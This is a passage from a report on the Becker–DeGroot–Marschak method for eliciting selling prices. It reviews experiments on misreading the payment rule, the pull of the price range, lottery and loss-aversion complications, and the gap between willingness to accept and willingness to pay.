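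Lloyd-Smith and Adamowicz also tested a private good, an hour of the participant's time to sort library books at a future date. Even a yes-or-no question can invite false answers for such a good, because people can decide later whether to sell. They gain by accepting low offers if this might help start a new payment scheme, or by refusing offers from an existing scheme in the hope of higher payments. Participants accepted more often when they read that their answers would determine only whether the researchers made an offer. In a follow-up question, 46% said they had mainly wanted to influence the payments and 16% that they had wanted to secure the offer.

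The participants then stated their minimum selling price for the hour under the BDM method. The average was $16.50 when the sale was hypothetical and between $17.80 and $19.20 in the three groups with real sales. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the difference in the vote, even though the same people took part in both.

Because the direction of the bias is uncertain, it is risky to apply remedies designed for buying prices to selling prices. A script that warns sellers against asking too much will make their answers worse if they already ask too little. A certainty follow-up has the opposite effect on selling prices from the one it has on buying prices. When a seller's unsure yes to an offer is counted as a no, fewer people seem to accept, and the estimated minimum selling price goes up. That might help with the Chinese livestock,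 for which unpaid asks were too low, but it could only have widened the gap in the vote on the $3.

Some researchers have written scripts for sellers. Lloyd-Smith and Adamowicz mention a survey in which Indian farmers read that the government had a limited budget for conservation payments and would choose only the cheapest offers. This gives farmers a reason not to haggle, without telling them that their answers are probably too high. But farmers who expect to be paid the amount they ask for would still do best to ask for somewhat more than their minimum. Lloyd-Smith and Adamowicz also caution that nobody knows whether such scripts make answers fully truthful.

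## Misreading the rule and being pulled by the price range

Even when the sale is real, sellers can ask for the wrong amount because they misunderstand the BDM rule. Cason and Plott studied this in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2014) by offering to buy cards whose value everybody knew. Several later experiments copy their design.

### A card worth $2

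Cason and Plott gave each of 245 students a card that the experimenters would redeem for $2. With no training, each student wrote an ask on the front, then pulled off a piece of tape to reveal a randomly drawn price. Under the BDM rule, the student either sold the card at that price or redeemed it for $2. The lowest possible price was $0, and the highest varied between $4 and $8.

Only 16.7% of the students asked for an amount within 5 cents of $2. They then received a second card, and 31.1% got that one right. The students who were wrong asked for more, on average, when the range of prices was wider, although the range does not affect the best answer.

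Most students with a wrong ask had little chance to notice their mistake. Only 28% of them lost money because of it, since for the rest the price under the tape did not fall between their ask and $2.

Cason and Plott concluded that some students had misread the rule as a first-price one, in which a successful seller receives their own ask. Under that rule, the best ask is halfway between the card's value and the highest possible price. It therefore rises with the price range, which would explain why the wrong asks rose too.

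Some of the students' answers supported this. After uncovering the price, the students wrote down how much the experimenters owed them, and 29 wrote their own ask. That is only 12% of the students, but the misreading could show up only among those who had sold their card, because everyone else was owed $2 under either rule.

The result also matters for theories of preference. A card that anyone can exchange for $2 is worth $2, so Cason and Plott argued that people whose asks changed with the price range were making a mistake, rather than showing preferences that depend on how a choice is presented.

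### Misreading or carelessness

Students who don't try hard will also give wrong answers. To tell the two problems apart, Cason and Plott fitted statistical models in which people favour asks with a high expected payoff but make errors. The probability of an ask b is proportional to

exp(λ U(b))

where U(b) is the expected payoff and λ measures how strongly money guides the choice. If λ is zero, every ask is equally likely. The larger λ is, the more closely the asks cluster around the best one. When all prices between $0 and H are equally likely, the expected-loss formula from the section on the payment rule turns this into

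exp(−λ (b − v)² / (2H))

If people understand the rule but answer carelessly, their asks should follow a bell curve centred on the true value v and cut off at the ends of the price range. People who misread the rule maximize the wrong payoff, so their curve is centred halfway between v and the highest possible price, H. With a $2 card and prices up to $8, careless students' asks should scatter around $2 and misreaders' asks around $5. A mixture model combines the two curves and estimates what share of the asks belongs to each. Cason and Plott found that the mistakes were not just random departures from a correct understanding, though they accepted that students might have misunderstood the rule in other ways.

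In Potsdam, where the instructions were very short and included no examples, the asks fit the first-price misreading well. Prices went up to 100, so a participant who misread the rule should have asked for 80 units for the object worth 60. Späth reports that 80 was the most common ask. For the object worth 30, a participant who misread the rule should have asked for 65, and the most common asks were 50 and 60. If 70% of the participants had misread the rule and chosen the best ask under that misreading, and the rest had asked for exactly what the object was worth, the average asks would have been 74 and 54.5. The actual averages were about 73 and 54.

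The match is not proof, because people might also choose 80, 60 and 50 simply because they are round numbers. But Späth also found that participants who spent longer on the instructions were more likely to give a best possible answer, by about 2 percentage points for every ten extra seconds. People who read slowly may simply be more careful in general, but one would expect this pattern if misunderstanding caused many of the errors.

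### Evidence against a single misreading

*Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people mistake the BDM method for a first-price task. If they do, they should do well when they face a real first-price task. The study broadly replicated the original card experiment, with even fewer correct asks (7.9% for the first card and 13.5% for the second). When participants saw both tasks side by side, they treated them as the same, despite a warning that they differed.

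People can treat two tasks alike without understanding either, so that similarity doesn't establish the misreading. Bull and colleagues compared behaviour across four related treatments and concluded that the misreading could explain the BDM asks but not the choices in the other treatments. Some participants must have been confused in other ways.

In *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, Drichoutis and Nayga (2020) ran a similar comparison with 269 students in Athens. The card was worth €5 and prices went up to €8. About half of the students sold it under the BDM rule, where the best ask was €5, and the others under a first-price rule, where it was €6.50. While they decided, some students had to remember a single letter and others a string of six. The hypothesis was that people are more likely to mistake a complicated rule for a simple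 one when their minds are busy.

| BDM asks close to | One letter to remember | Six letters to remember | If asks were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5, the honest ask | 15.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| €6.50, the misreader's ask | 2.3% | 10.7% | 6.5% |

"Close" means within 4%, and the last column assumes that every ask from €0 to €8 is equally likely. With the six letters, more students looked like misreaders and fewer looked like honest sellers. But the estimate of λ for this group was close to zero, and Drichoutis and Nayga conclude that the students were choosing more or less at random. Students who did worse on a reasoning test made more mistakes under the BDM rule, but not under the first-price rule.

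Among the students with only one letter to remember, the mixture model estimated the share of misreaders at 8%. Drichoutis and Nayga take this as a sign that the misreading did not occur, but the standard error was 29 percentage points, so the true share could have been well over half. The model of honest sellers who make errors fitted the asks only slightly better than the model of misreaders. Even the better-fitting model implied typical errors of about €2.60 on a range of €8, so the asks were too scattered to give much support to any explanation.

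The rule does not always lead to such low accuracy. Späth mentions that Burchardi and others (2021) observed about 86% optimal bids in a field experiment in Uganda. Their paper's title describes a test of ways to measure willingness to pay, while the card experiments were about selling. The setting and participants also differed, so it is hard to tell why the Ugandan participants did so much better.

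### How far the range pulls asks

Wrong asks rose with the price range in the original card experiment, and researchers have since varied the range more systematically. Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2025), in *BDM Variance Pre-Analysis Plan*, describe an online experiment designed for 300 people, each of whom would sell a card worth $3 three times. The highest possible price was $4, $6 or $12, in random order. Participants had to answer 11 questions about the rule correctly before they could go on. Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2026), in *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan*, give the results:

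| Highest possible price | Honest ask | Misreader's best ask | Actual mean ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $3 | $3.50 | $2.68 |
| $6 | $3 | $4.50 | $3.41 |
| $12 | $3 | $7.50 | $5.45 |

Each extra dollar at the top of the range raised the average asking price by about 35 cents. With the widest range, people asked for nearly twice what the card was worth.

The ask of $2.68 is the most informative number, because the first-price misreading can't explain it. Someone who expects to receive their own ask has no reason to ask for less than $3, since they would be selling at a loss. Honest sellers ask for exactly $3, so no mixture of honest sellers and perfect misreaders can average less than that. The online panel from the section on partial payment also averaged less than $3, asking for $2.71 for a $3 card when prices went up to $4.

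A pull toward the middle of the range describes the panel's asks better. The last column of the next table is the card's value moved 40% of the way to the middle of the range, plus 10 cents. Those two numbers were chosen to fit the data, but with only those two, the formula comes within 7 cents of all six averages.

| Card value | Highest possible price | Middle of the range | Actual mean ask | Mean ask with a 40% pull |
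|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4 | $2.00 | $1.48 | $1.50 |
| $1 | $5 | $2.50 | $1.67 | $1.70 |
| $1 | $6 | $3.00 | $1.90 | $1.90 |
| $3 | $4 | $2.00 | $2.71 | $2.70 |
| $3 | $5 | $2.50 | $2.92 | $2.90 |
| $3 | $6 | $3.00 | $3.17 | $3.10 |

In survey experiments, this pull can make a text's effect look smaller than it is. If every ask moves 40% of the way to the same midpoint, the difference between two groups shrinks by 40%, so a text that lowers people's true minimum by $10 would appear to lower it by only $6. The direction of the effect would still be right. Giving both groups the same range keeps the comparison fair, because with different ranges the groups could appear to differ even if the text did nothing.

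Horlick and colleagues designed a follow-up for February 2026 that better separates the pull of the price range from misreading. It keeps the highest price at $12 and varies the value of the card, which is $3, $6 or $9. They predict that people will ask for too much for the $3 card, about the right amount for the $6 card and too little for the $9 card. Misreaders should ask for $7.50, $9 and $10.50, which is too much every time. The $9 card is therefore the clearest test, because the two explanations predict opposite errors for it. The plan called for 75 participants, and the public registration contains predictions but no results.

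### Buyers who knew the most likely price

Goods such as headphones don't have their value printed on them as the cards do, so a price range might affect people's idea of what they are worth. Horlick and colleagues list eight studies that found systematic departures from honest answers, including one by Bohm, Lindén and Sonnegård (1997) and one by Mamadehussene and Sguera (2023). Tymula, Woelbert and Glimcher (2013), in *Flexible valuations for consumer goods as measured by the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism*, cite Bohm and colleagues, and later work by Mazar, Kőszegi and Ariely, as evidence that people state higher values when the randomly drawn price is likely to be high. Those two experiments compared only a pair of extreme price distributions.

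Tymula and colleagues tested whether the effect persists in people who understand the rule. They asked 27 volunteers at New York University to bid for a backpack, an iPod and a pair of headphones. Only people who had answered every comprehension question correctly could take part, and they had five practice rounds first. Participants completed about 140 rounds on average, and after each one they saw the price and whether they would have bought the good. At the end, one randomly chosen round counted.

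Prices always ran from $1 to $50. In every round, one randomly chosen price had a 51% chance of coming up, and each other price had a 1% chance. Participants saw the likely price before they bid. It should not have affected their bids, because a buyer who values the headphones at $20 should bid $20 whichever price is likely.

The likely price affected bids mainly when it was close to what the person usually bid. When it was within about $3.35 of a participant's average bid for a good, each extra dollar on the likely price raised the bid by 41 cents, compared with only 9 cents over all rounds. About half the participants showed a detectable effect for at least one of the goods, though often not for the others. People who said they badly wanted a good reacted to a wider range of likely prices.

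The likely price affected bids as much in the second half of the experiment as in the first, so practice did not reduce the effect. Bids for the same good did vary less in the second half, which suggests that people became surer of what they wanted to pay. Tymula and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is an unlikely cause of the effect. However, their sample was small, and the experiment measured buying prices rather than selling prices. Participants also had little reason to resist the influence of the likely price, because only one round in about 140 was paid.

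### Four explanations of the range effect

Sellers' asks could follow the prices on offer because sellers misread the rule, because errors cost them little, because they anchor on those prices, or because their preferences depend on context. More than one of these explanations may apply. They predict different errors and differ in what should make the effect go away.

| Explanation | Predicted errors in asks | What should remove the range effect |
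|---|---|---|
| First-price misreading | Too high, and never below the true value | A correct understanding of the payment |
| Cheap errors | On both sides of the true value | Much larger penalties for mistakes |
| Anchoring | Toward whatever number is in view | Removing the number |
| Context-dependent preferences | None, because the value itself changes | Only a change in the likely prices |

The misreading probably explains many of the errors in Potsdam and in the original card experiment, where people had little help with the rule. It can't explain asks below a card's value, and it doesn't fit the New York bids well. A buyer who expects to pay their own bid should bid exactly the likely price whenever that price is below what the good is worth to them, even if it is $15 below. But the New York participants mostly ignored likely prices that were far from their usual bids.

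When mistakes cost sellers little, they can bias the average asking price in either direction. If a card is worth $3 to the seller and prices go up to $12, there is far more room for mistakes above $3 than below it, so careless asking prices will average more than $3. If prices go up to only $4, there is more room below $3, and the average will be too low. A wider range also spreads out the asking prices, because it lowers the expected loss from any given mistake.

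In its simple form, however, this explanation makes a wrong prediction. In the statistical model above, cutting the chance of payment from 100% to 0.2% has the same effect as dividing λ by 500, which should make asks almost random and nearly the same for both cards. But Drichoutis and colleagues found errors of about the same size at every chance of payment, including zero. People evidently try to answer sensibly for reasons other than money. Stakes of $50 or $100 might still make them more careful, but the experiments with cards worth a few dollars can't test this.

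The cheap-error explanation also predicts the wrong direction for bids in New York. Suppose a buyer values the headphones at $20 and the likely price is $22. If the round counts, a bid of $23 costs this buyer about a dollar on average, because it will probably lead to a purchase at $22, while a bid of $17 costs about 3 cents. Buyers who avoid only expensive mistakes should therefore bid less when the likely price is just above their value, but participants' bids moved toward the likely price.

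Anchoring means people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. It fits the pull toward the middle of the range, and it should occur even when people understand the rule perfectly. If anchoring is at work, a number should affect asks even if it has nothing to do with the payment. In most card experiments, the range of possible prices was also the range of permitted answers, so these experiments can't show which one caused the pull. A researcher could separate them by letting everyone answer on a scale from $0 to $12 while drawing prices up to $6 for some and $12 for others. If the average asks were the same in both groups, that would point to the answer scale as the cause.

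The price range might also give people information about the product. Tymula and colleagues point out that people who are unsure of a product's value may take high prices as a sign of quality. That inference is sensible for a real product in an unfamiliar category, but it can't apply to a card with $3 printed on it or to headphones that a person has already priced 50 times.

If preferences depend on context, the price range changes what the good is worth to the person, so there is no single true minimum that the ask could misstate. The effect should then persist despite training, experience and high stakes, and in New York it did persist despite training and experience. But an effect caused by anchoring could persist too. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to show all participants a prominent price but make that price likely for only some of them. If preferences depend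 on what people expect to pay, only the participants for whom the price was likely should react. Tymula and colleagues did not run this comparison, and they found no existing theory of uncertain values or unusual preferences that accounts for all of their results. For cards with a fixed value, context-dependent preferences are the least plausible of the four explanations.

Horlick and colleagues had proposed that people might ask for too much because they dislike uncertain payoffs. The results did not support this explanation, because people's attitudes to risk were unrelated to how much the price range affected them. With prices up to $12, a seller who asks for $12 is certain to keep a card worth $3, while a seller who asks for $3 might end up with anything from $3 to $12. Asking for $12 would be a strange kind of caution, since asking for $3 also guarantees at least $3 and yields about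 $6.40 on average. A seller would also have to ask for more than about $10 to make the payoff less variable than it is after asking for $3.

In these experiments, misreading the rule seems to be a large problem when instructions are short. Even with thorough instructions, people's stated prices are still pulled toward the numbers they are shown. Anchoring is the explanation that best fits this remaining pull, but nobody has run the experiment that would confirm it.

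### Announcing or hiding the range

One remedy is not to tell sellers the range. An honest ask is best for any range, so hiding the range does not affect the proof. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) describes an earlier study of social media that hid the range. Participants could type any amount, and the researchers did not tell them that no offer would exceed $170. In the analysis, the researchers counted any larger answer as $170.

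Hiding the range removes one anchor and leaves people who misread the rule without a known maximum to aim for. But sellers may then guess the range, and their guesses could depend on the treatment. Somebody who has just read about data leaks might ask for more because they expect a company to offer more for their data. The researcher would mistake this for a change in how much the person values privacy. A hidden range can also make people suspect that the researcher will set the price after seeing their ask. The tape on the original cards addresses this suspicion well, because the price was already there when the student wrote the ask. An online survey could show participants a code that locks in the price before they answer.

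Hiding the range also achieves little if people answer with a slider, because they can see its ends just as easily as an announced range. None of the card experiments compared hidden and announced ranges, so the choice rests on these arguments for now. A researcher who announces the range can measure its effect by giving a random half of each treatment group a wider one. If this changes the average ask a lot, the researcher should not report the level as a measure of what the good is worth.

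### What training achieves

The BDM method is difficult partly because the advantage of an honest ask is hard to see. Drichoutis and Nayga discuss Li (2017), who calls a strategy obviously dominant if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative. An honest ask in the BDM method does not meet this definition. With a $2 card and prices up to $8, the worst result of an honest ask is $2, while a seller who asks for $3 might get $8. To see that the honest ask is better, sellers have to compare the two asks at each possible price, and few people do this unprompted. Li found that people choose the best strategy much more often in an auction where the price rises step by step than in a sealed second-price auction, although the two are equivalent in theory.

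A little experience helps. In three experiments with cards, the share of asks within 5 cents of the best one roughly doubled on the second attempt:

| Experiment | First card | Second card |
|---|---|---|
| Cason and Plott | 16.7% | 31.1% |
| Bull and colleagues | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| Drichoutis and Nayga, one letter to remember | 7.6% | 16.7% |

Even then, more than two-thirds of the participants were wrong. One or two practice rounds may not teach much, because a wrong ask usually costs nothing and can still earn money on a lucky draw. Practice might be more useful if participants saw what their ask would have earned at several prices, including one where it loses money.

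Examples and comprehension questions have had disappointing results. The online panel had both, but only 15.5% of its asks were exactly right, close to the share among the untrained students. Drichoutis and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding caused the errors in their experiment, because they had taken so much care to prevent it. They also mention that Brown and others (2023) found similar errors in several formats that are equivalent to the BDM method but easier to follow.

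But participants who have to answer a quiz correctly to go on can pass without understanding the rule, by clicking until they hit the right answer. Horlick and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out for their 11 questions, so they record how many wrong attempts each person makes.

Späth suggests testing respondents with an object of known value. Before asking about a social media account, a survey could let respondents sell a card worth $2, with prices up to $8. An ask near $5 would suggest the first-price misreading, and the researcher could explain the rule again. Both steps have to come before respondents see the text whose effect the researcher wants to measure. If the text makes people more or less careful, dropping everyone who fails a later test would make the two groups no longer comparable. Dropping people also changes whom the results describe, since those who fail are likely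 to differ from those who pass.

Researchers can also tell participants that an honest ask is in their interest, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did at length in 1971. The advice is true, and it spares people a calculation that most of them will not make. But participants may follow the advice without understanding the rule. Someone who holds a card marked "$2" and reads "it is best to state the true value" only has to copy the number. The researcher will see near-perfect asks and may conclude that the method works, but the same participant has no number to copy when asked about giving up Facebook for a month.

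Drichoutis and colleagues describe a stricter standard, behavioural incentive compatibility, proposed by Danz and others (2022). It requires that people actually respond to the incentives by telling the truth. One test is to explain the incentives more fully and see whether answers improve. Another is to remove the story about prices and values and let people choose directly among the payoffs that each answer would bring. If they don't pick the payoffs attached to the honest answer, any honest answers people give are not due to the incentives.

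A researcher who wants to know someone's minimum may not care whether that person states it out of self-interest or because they were told to. But if they state it because they were told to, the instruction works much like an honesty oath, and the expensive random draw adds little. Obedience also depends on trust in the researcher, which a treatment such as the text about data leaks can weaken.

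## Lotteries, loss aversion and the gap between selling and buying prices

A participant who fully understands the BDM rule may still do best to ask for more or less than their true minimum. The proof that stating the true minimum is optimal assumes that a good's value to its owner doesn't depend on the other possible outcomes of the draw. Some people's preferences violate this assumption, and better instructions would not give them a reason to state their true minimum.

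### When the good is a gamble

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak designed their method for pricing gambles, but the proof is most vulnerable when the item for sale is a gamble. Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, proved that the usual experiments reveal people's true minimum prices for gambles only if those people's preferences follow expected utility theory. The seller of a lottery ticket faces two lotteries in a row. The price draw decides whether they keep the ticket, and if they do, the ticket may win or lose. A seller who works out the overall chance of each final amount is choosing between these combined lotteries.

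Combining the lotteries does no harm under expected utility theory, because the theory assumes the independence axiom. If you prefer $30 to a ticket, you should also prefer a coin toss between $30 and $80 to a coin toss between the ticket and $80. Both coin tosses include the $80, so it should not affect your choice.

Here is an invented seller who violates the axiom. This seller is pessimistic, and treats the chance of getting at least a certain amount as if it were the square of its actual probability. A ticket that pays $100 or nothing with equal probability is then worth

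0.5² × $100 = $25

Now suppose the drawn price will be either $30 or $80, with equal probability. If the seller asks for $25, they sell either way. They are certain to get at least $30 and have a 50% chance of getting $50 more, which is worth

$30 + 0.5² × $50 = $42.50

If they ask for $40, they keep the ticket when the draw is $30. They then have a 75% chance of ending up with at least $80 and a 25% chance of getting another $20 on top, which is worth

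0.75² × $80 + 0.25² × $20 = $46.25

The seller should therefore ask for $40, even though they would rather have $30 than the ticket. In a simple choice between the two, the $30 is attractive because it is certain. When the draw might also bring $80, the payoff is uncertain at either asking price, so selling for $30 is much less attractive.

This seller has consistent preferences but would choose $30 over the ticket and then price the ticket at $40, which looks like the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found. Karni and Safra showed that reversals could come from the way experimenters measure prices, rather than from people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

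Karni and Safra's explanation is unconvincing for most actual reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students reversed their preferences even more often when the sales were imaginary and there was no draw to combine with the bet. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* reports that later experiments contradicted this explanation and several others.

Many people may also never combine the lotteries. If the pessimistic seller considers each price separately, the ticket is worth $25 to them at every price, and an honest ask is again best. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*, cite several experiments suggesting that the problem matters little in practice, though they note some exceptions. Calford and Chakraborty later found distorted lottery choices, which is a reason not to dismiss the problem,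 at least for gambles.

### When a sale feels like a loss

Horowitz (2006), in *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism is not necessarily incentive compatible*, extended the problem to goods that aren't gambles themselves, such as a pen. The BDM method makes the pen part of a gamble, because its owner doesn't know whether they will go home with the pen or with money.

If the pen is worth exactly $2 to its owner in every situation, even a pessimistic owner should ask for $2, because that ask gives them at least as much as any other at every drawn price. The proof fails only if the pen's dollar value to its owner changes with what might happen in the draw.

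Loss aversion can produce such a change. A loss-averse person minds losing something more than they would enjoy gaining it. In a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, people feel a loss when they end up with less than they expected. Selling a pen will therefore feel like a loss to someone who fully expected to keep it, but will hardly bother someone who expected to sell it.

A stripped-down version of this idea, which ignores gains and any disappointment about money, gives the seller's minimum as

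v(1 + ak)

where v is what the pen is worth without any sense of loss, k is the probability with which the owner expects to keep it, and a measures how much an unexpected loss hurts. The next table uses v = $2 and a = 0.5, with all prices from $0 upwards equally likely. The ask affects the chance of a sale, and the chance of a sale affects the ask, so each amount is the one at which the two agree.

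| What the owner expects | Lowest acceptable price |
|---|---|
| To keep the pen for certain | $3.00 |
| A 1% chance that the answer counts, with prices up to $8 | $2.99 |
| A certain BDM draw with prices up to $4 | $2.67 |
| A certain BDM draw with prices up to $8 | $2.29 |
| To sell the pen for certain | $2.00 |

Such a person has no single true minimum for a better procedure to uncover. Partial payment also affects their minimum, because people who will probably keep the good have more to lose by selling it. The earlier result that an honest ask is best at any chance of payment holds only for people whose minimum does not depend on that chance.

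The model also predicts that a wider price range lowers asking prices, because it makes a sale more likely. In the card experiments, a wider range raised them. But those experiments are a poor test of the theory, because nobody has a reason to feel attached to a card that is equivalent to cash. The steak bids don't settle the question either, because the bidders were buying. A proper test would vary the chance of a sale for something that people own and like.

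### Why owners ask for more

Loss aversion is also the most common explanation of the gap between selling and buying prices, which economists call the endowment effect. In its simplest form, a person's reference point is what they own now. A loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain, where λ is greater than 1. If the pleasure of getting a mug is worth G dollars, then

WTA = λG and WTP = G/λ

because the seller loses a mug and the buyer loses money. With G = $3.50 and λ = 1.5, the selling price is $5.25 and the buying price $2.33, close to the medians in the Cornell mug experiment from the beginning of this report.

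Kahneman and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation, that sellers asked for more because their free mug made them slightly richer than buyers. In two further experiments, they added "choosers", who did not own a mug but could pick either a mug or a sum of money at each price. Choosers and sellers had the same options and were equally well off. Sellers valued the mugs at $6.89 on average, choosers at $3.05 and buyers at $1.91. A difference in wealth can't explain why sellers wanted more than twice as much as choosers.

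This result fits loss aversion, since only the sellers had a mug to lose. But a single λ implies a fixed ratio between sellers' and choosers' valuations, whether or not they like mugs. *What Can I Get For It?*, by Lunn and Lunn, found instead that the ratio was higher for people who valued a good less as choosers. It is also hard to infer the cause of the gap from its size. According to *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity*, loss aversion and a theory in which people misweigh probabilities predict very similar gaps, and no single version of loss aversion fitted all of the experiment's results.

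### Can training remove the gap?

If sellers ask for too much because they misunderstand the task, the gap might not reflect preferences at all. The first-price misreading, for example, would raise asks and lower bids. *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (Plott and Zeiler, 2005) tested this by combining all the precautions earlier researchers had thought important, including anonymous answers, training and paid practice with the BDM method.

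The training was unusually thorough. The experimenter worked through examples, told participants that stating their true value was the best strategy, and explained why. A table on the board showed how often each digit appeared in the list that generated the random prices, so participants could see that the prices weren't rigged. Participants also put a copy of each answer into a box so they couldn't change it later. In the main version, they practiced by buying and selling 14 lotteries before they priced a mug.

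The 74 participants showed no gap for mugs. Plott and Zeiler concluded that the earlier mug experiments did not support the loss-aversion account. But they had introduced all the precautions together, so nobody could tell which one had removed the gap.

Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated Plott and Zeiler's experiment with 100 participants and again found no gap between selling and buying prices for mugs. But they found a persistent gap for the lotteries, and pointed out that Plott and Zeiler's unpublished practice data contained one too. If the training removes misunderstandings about the BDM method, it is odd that the gap for lotteries remains.

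In their reply, *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2010) argued that the lottery rounds were only practice and that participants had misunderstood the lotteries. Some of the "lotteries" always paid the same amount, such as 20 pence. On average, about 23% of Isoni and colleagues' participants got the value of these wrong, compared with 3.4% of Plott and Zeiler's.

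The reply also discussed extreme answers. In Isoni and colleagues' data for the larger lotteries, 7.3% of selling prices were at or above the highest prize and 1.8% were at or below the lowest. Among buying prices, 3.8% were at or above the highest prize and 14% were at or below the lowest. Plott and Zeiler suggest that sellers tend to imagine winning and buyers losing, so that the two groups are not valuing the same lottery.

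This is possible, but Plott and Zeiler present it as a conjecture, and most answers were not extreme. The error rates also weaken their own explanation of why the gap for mugs disappeared. If a fifth or more of Isoni and colleagues' participants could not price a guaranteed 20 pence, the gap is unlikely to have disappeared because participants understood the task. Isoni and colleagues suggested that buyers spend more freely when they have just received cash for showing up. Plott and Zeiler replied that one could test this by adding such a payment to the original mug experiment and checking whether the gap disappears.

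In 2014, researchers at the University of Zurich identified the participants who understood the rule and looked for a gap among them, rather than trying to train everyone. They analysed the answers of 139 students, who were either buyers or sellers. The students marked whether they would trade at each of 21 prices from 0 to 20 francs, first for a card worth 8.50 francs and then for a box of fine chocolates. They also had to enter what they would end up with at each price, and earned 2 francs if they got everything right at the first attempt.

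For the card, buying and selling prices did not differ significantly, and 70.5% of the students gave a best possible answer. The researchers classified 81 students as understanding the method because they priced the card correctly and entered both sets of payoffs without mistakes.

| Average price of the chocolates, in francs | Buyers | Sellers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.78 | 8.62 | 3.84 |
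| Students who understood the method | 4.63 | 7.65 | 3.02 |
| Other students | 5.00 | 9.91 | 4.91 |

Confusion may have widened the gap, but nearly four-fifths of it remained among the students who understood the method. The buyers and sellers in this group had all priced the card correctly in their own role, so the rule is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, then repeated the experiment with training and did find a gap for mugs. The gap appeared even among the most rational participants, who never chose a clearly worse option in the practice rounds. A similar experiment with USB sticks gave the same result.

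| Experiment | Ordinary goods | Lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Plott and Zeiler | No gap for mugs | Gap in the practice rounds |
| Isoni and colleagues | No gap for mugs | Gap |
| University of Zurich | Gap for chocolates | Not tested |
| Fehr and colleagues | Gap for mugs and USB sticks | Gap |

A gap can therefore arise without misunderstanding, though misunderstanding can widen it. Nobody has explained why the same training removed the gap for mugs in two experiments but not in a third. Plott and Zeiler had warned that their procedures might not work everywhere, because there is no general theory of what people misunderstand.

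Practice at trading may matter more than practice with the BDM method. Experienced traders tend to show a smaller gap, but people with a small gap may also be more likely to become traders. List addressed this problem in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* with a field experiment that gave people market experience, and found that experience alone can remove the gap. Most survey respondents have no such experience with the goods that interest researchers, because goods that people trade regularly already have a market price.

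### Selling and buying prices in the same person

Even if selling prices are higher than buying prices, the two might still rank people in the same way, so that those who would pay the most for a good would also demand the most to give it up. Most experiments can't test this, because each participant either buys or sells.

*Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) reports four surveys with a total of 4,000 American adults, whom the polling company YouGov selected to represent the population. Each person sold two lottery tickets and bought two identical ones, using price lists with real payments. A typical ticket paid either 10,000 points (about $10) or nothing, with equal probability.

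On average, people demanded 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and would pay 68% to buy it. For a ticket with an expected value of $5, that is $4.50 and $3.40. But people differed widely. Only 58% asked for more than they would pay, 12% gave the same price for both, and 30% asked for less than they would pay.

The correlation between buying and selling prices was −0.11, where 1 means that they rise together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Knowing what someone would pay for a ticket therefore barely helps to predict what they would accept for it. Careless answers can't explain this, because selling prices for the two tickets had a correlation of about 0.7, and so did buying prices. People answered both questions consistently, but their answers measured different things.

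Other questions in the surveys support this. People who set high selling prices tended to take more risks on questions about giving up a gamble for money (a correlation of 0.66), but not on questions about giving up money for a gamble. People who set high buying prices tended to take more risks only on the second kind of question. Chapman and colleagues suggest that people's attitude to risk depends on whether they feel they are selling or buying.

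The surveys also tested whether loss aversion causes the gap. If it does, people who avoid gambles with possible losses should have the largest gaps. None of the three measures of loss aversion showed this pattern, although one earlier study of Brown University students did. Caution is an alternative explanation that fits the new results. Someone who isn't especially afraid of losses, but thinks a mug is worth somewhere between $2 and $6 to them, may refuse to sell it for less than $6 or buy it for more than $2.

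The weak correlation may not hold for every group or every good. It was 0.32 among people with the top 5% of scores on a short intelligence test and 0.16 among students at the University of Pittsburgh. It would probably also be higher for many physical goods. In their earlier paper, Chapman and colleagues give the example of a food allergy, which should lower both the most someone would pay for a food and the least they would accept for it. Nobody has measured the correlation for such goods in a comparable sample.

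### Choosing between the two prices

A selling price is the right measure when people already have something and the researcher wants to know how much money they would accept to give it up, as with compensation for a lost view or an offer to buy back hunting permits. A buying price suits things people don't have yet, such as a new product. If people own neither option and will get one of them, the choosers' question fits best, because sellers' answers would also reflect a reluctance to give up something they own.

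Researchers can't reliably convert buying prices into selling prices, although buying prices are often easier and cheaper to collect. In the American surveys, the ratio of selling to buying prices was 2.07 on average, but its median was only 1.18. Doubling everyone's buying price would get the average ratio about right but give the wrong selling price for most people. No other multiplier would do much better, because it would leave the ranking of people unchanged. If the correlation between buying and selling prices is close to zero, people with high buying prices are no more likely than others to have high selling prices.

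Buying prices can also miss the effect of a treatment. Many people would pay nothing for a social media account that has always been free, even if they would want $40 to give it up for a month. A text about data leaks might lower their selling price to $30, but it can't lower a buying price that is already zero.

If expectations shape selling prices, a treatment that makes people think a sale is more likely could lower their asking prices without changing how much they like the good. Giving both groups the same price range and the same chance of payment helps, but the treatment text could still change what people expect. To check for this, the researcher can ask both groups how likely they think a sale is after they have stated their prices. This question should carry no reward for accuracy, because a reward could distort the asking prices.

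## Price lists, single offers and other ways to elicit a selling price

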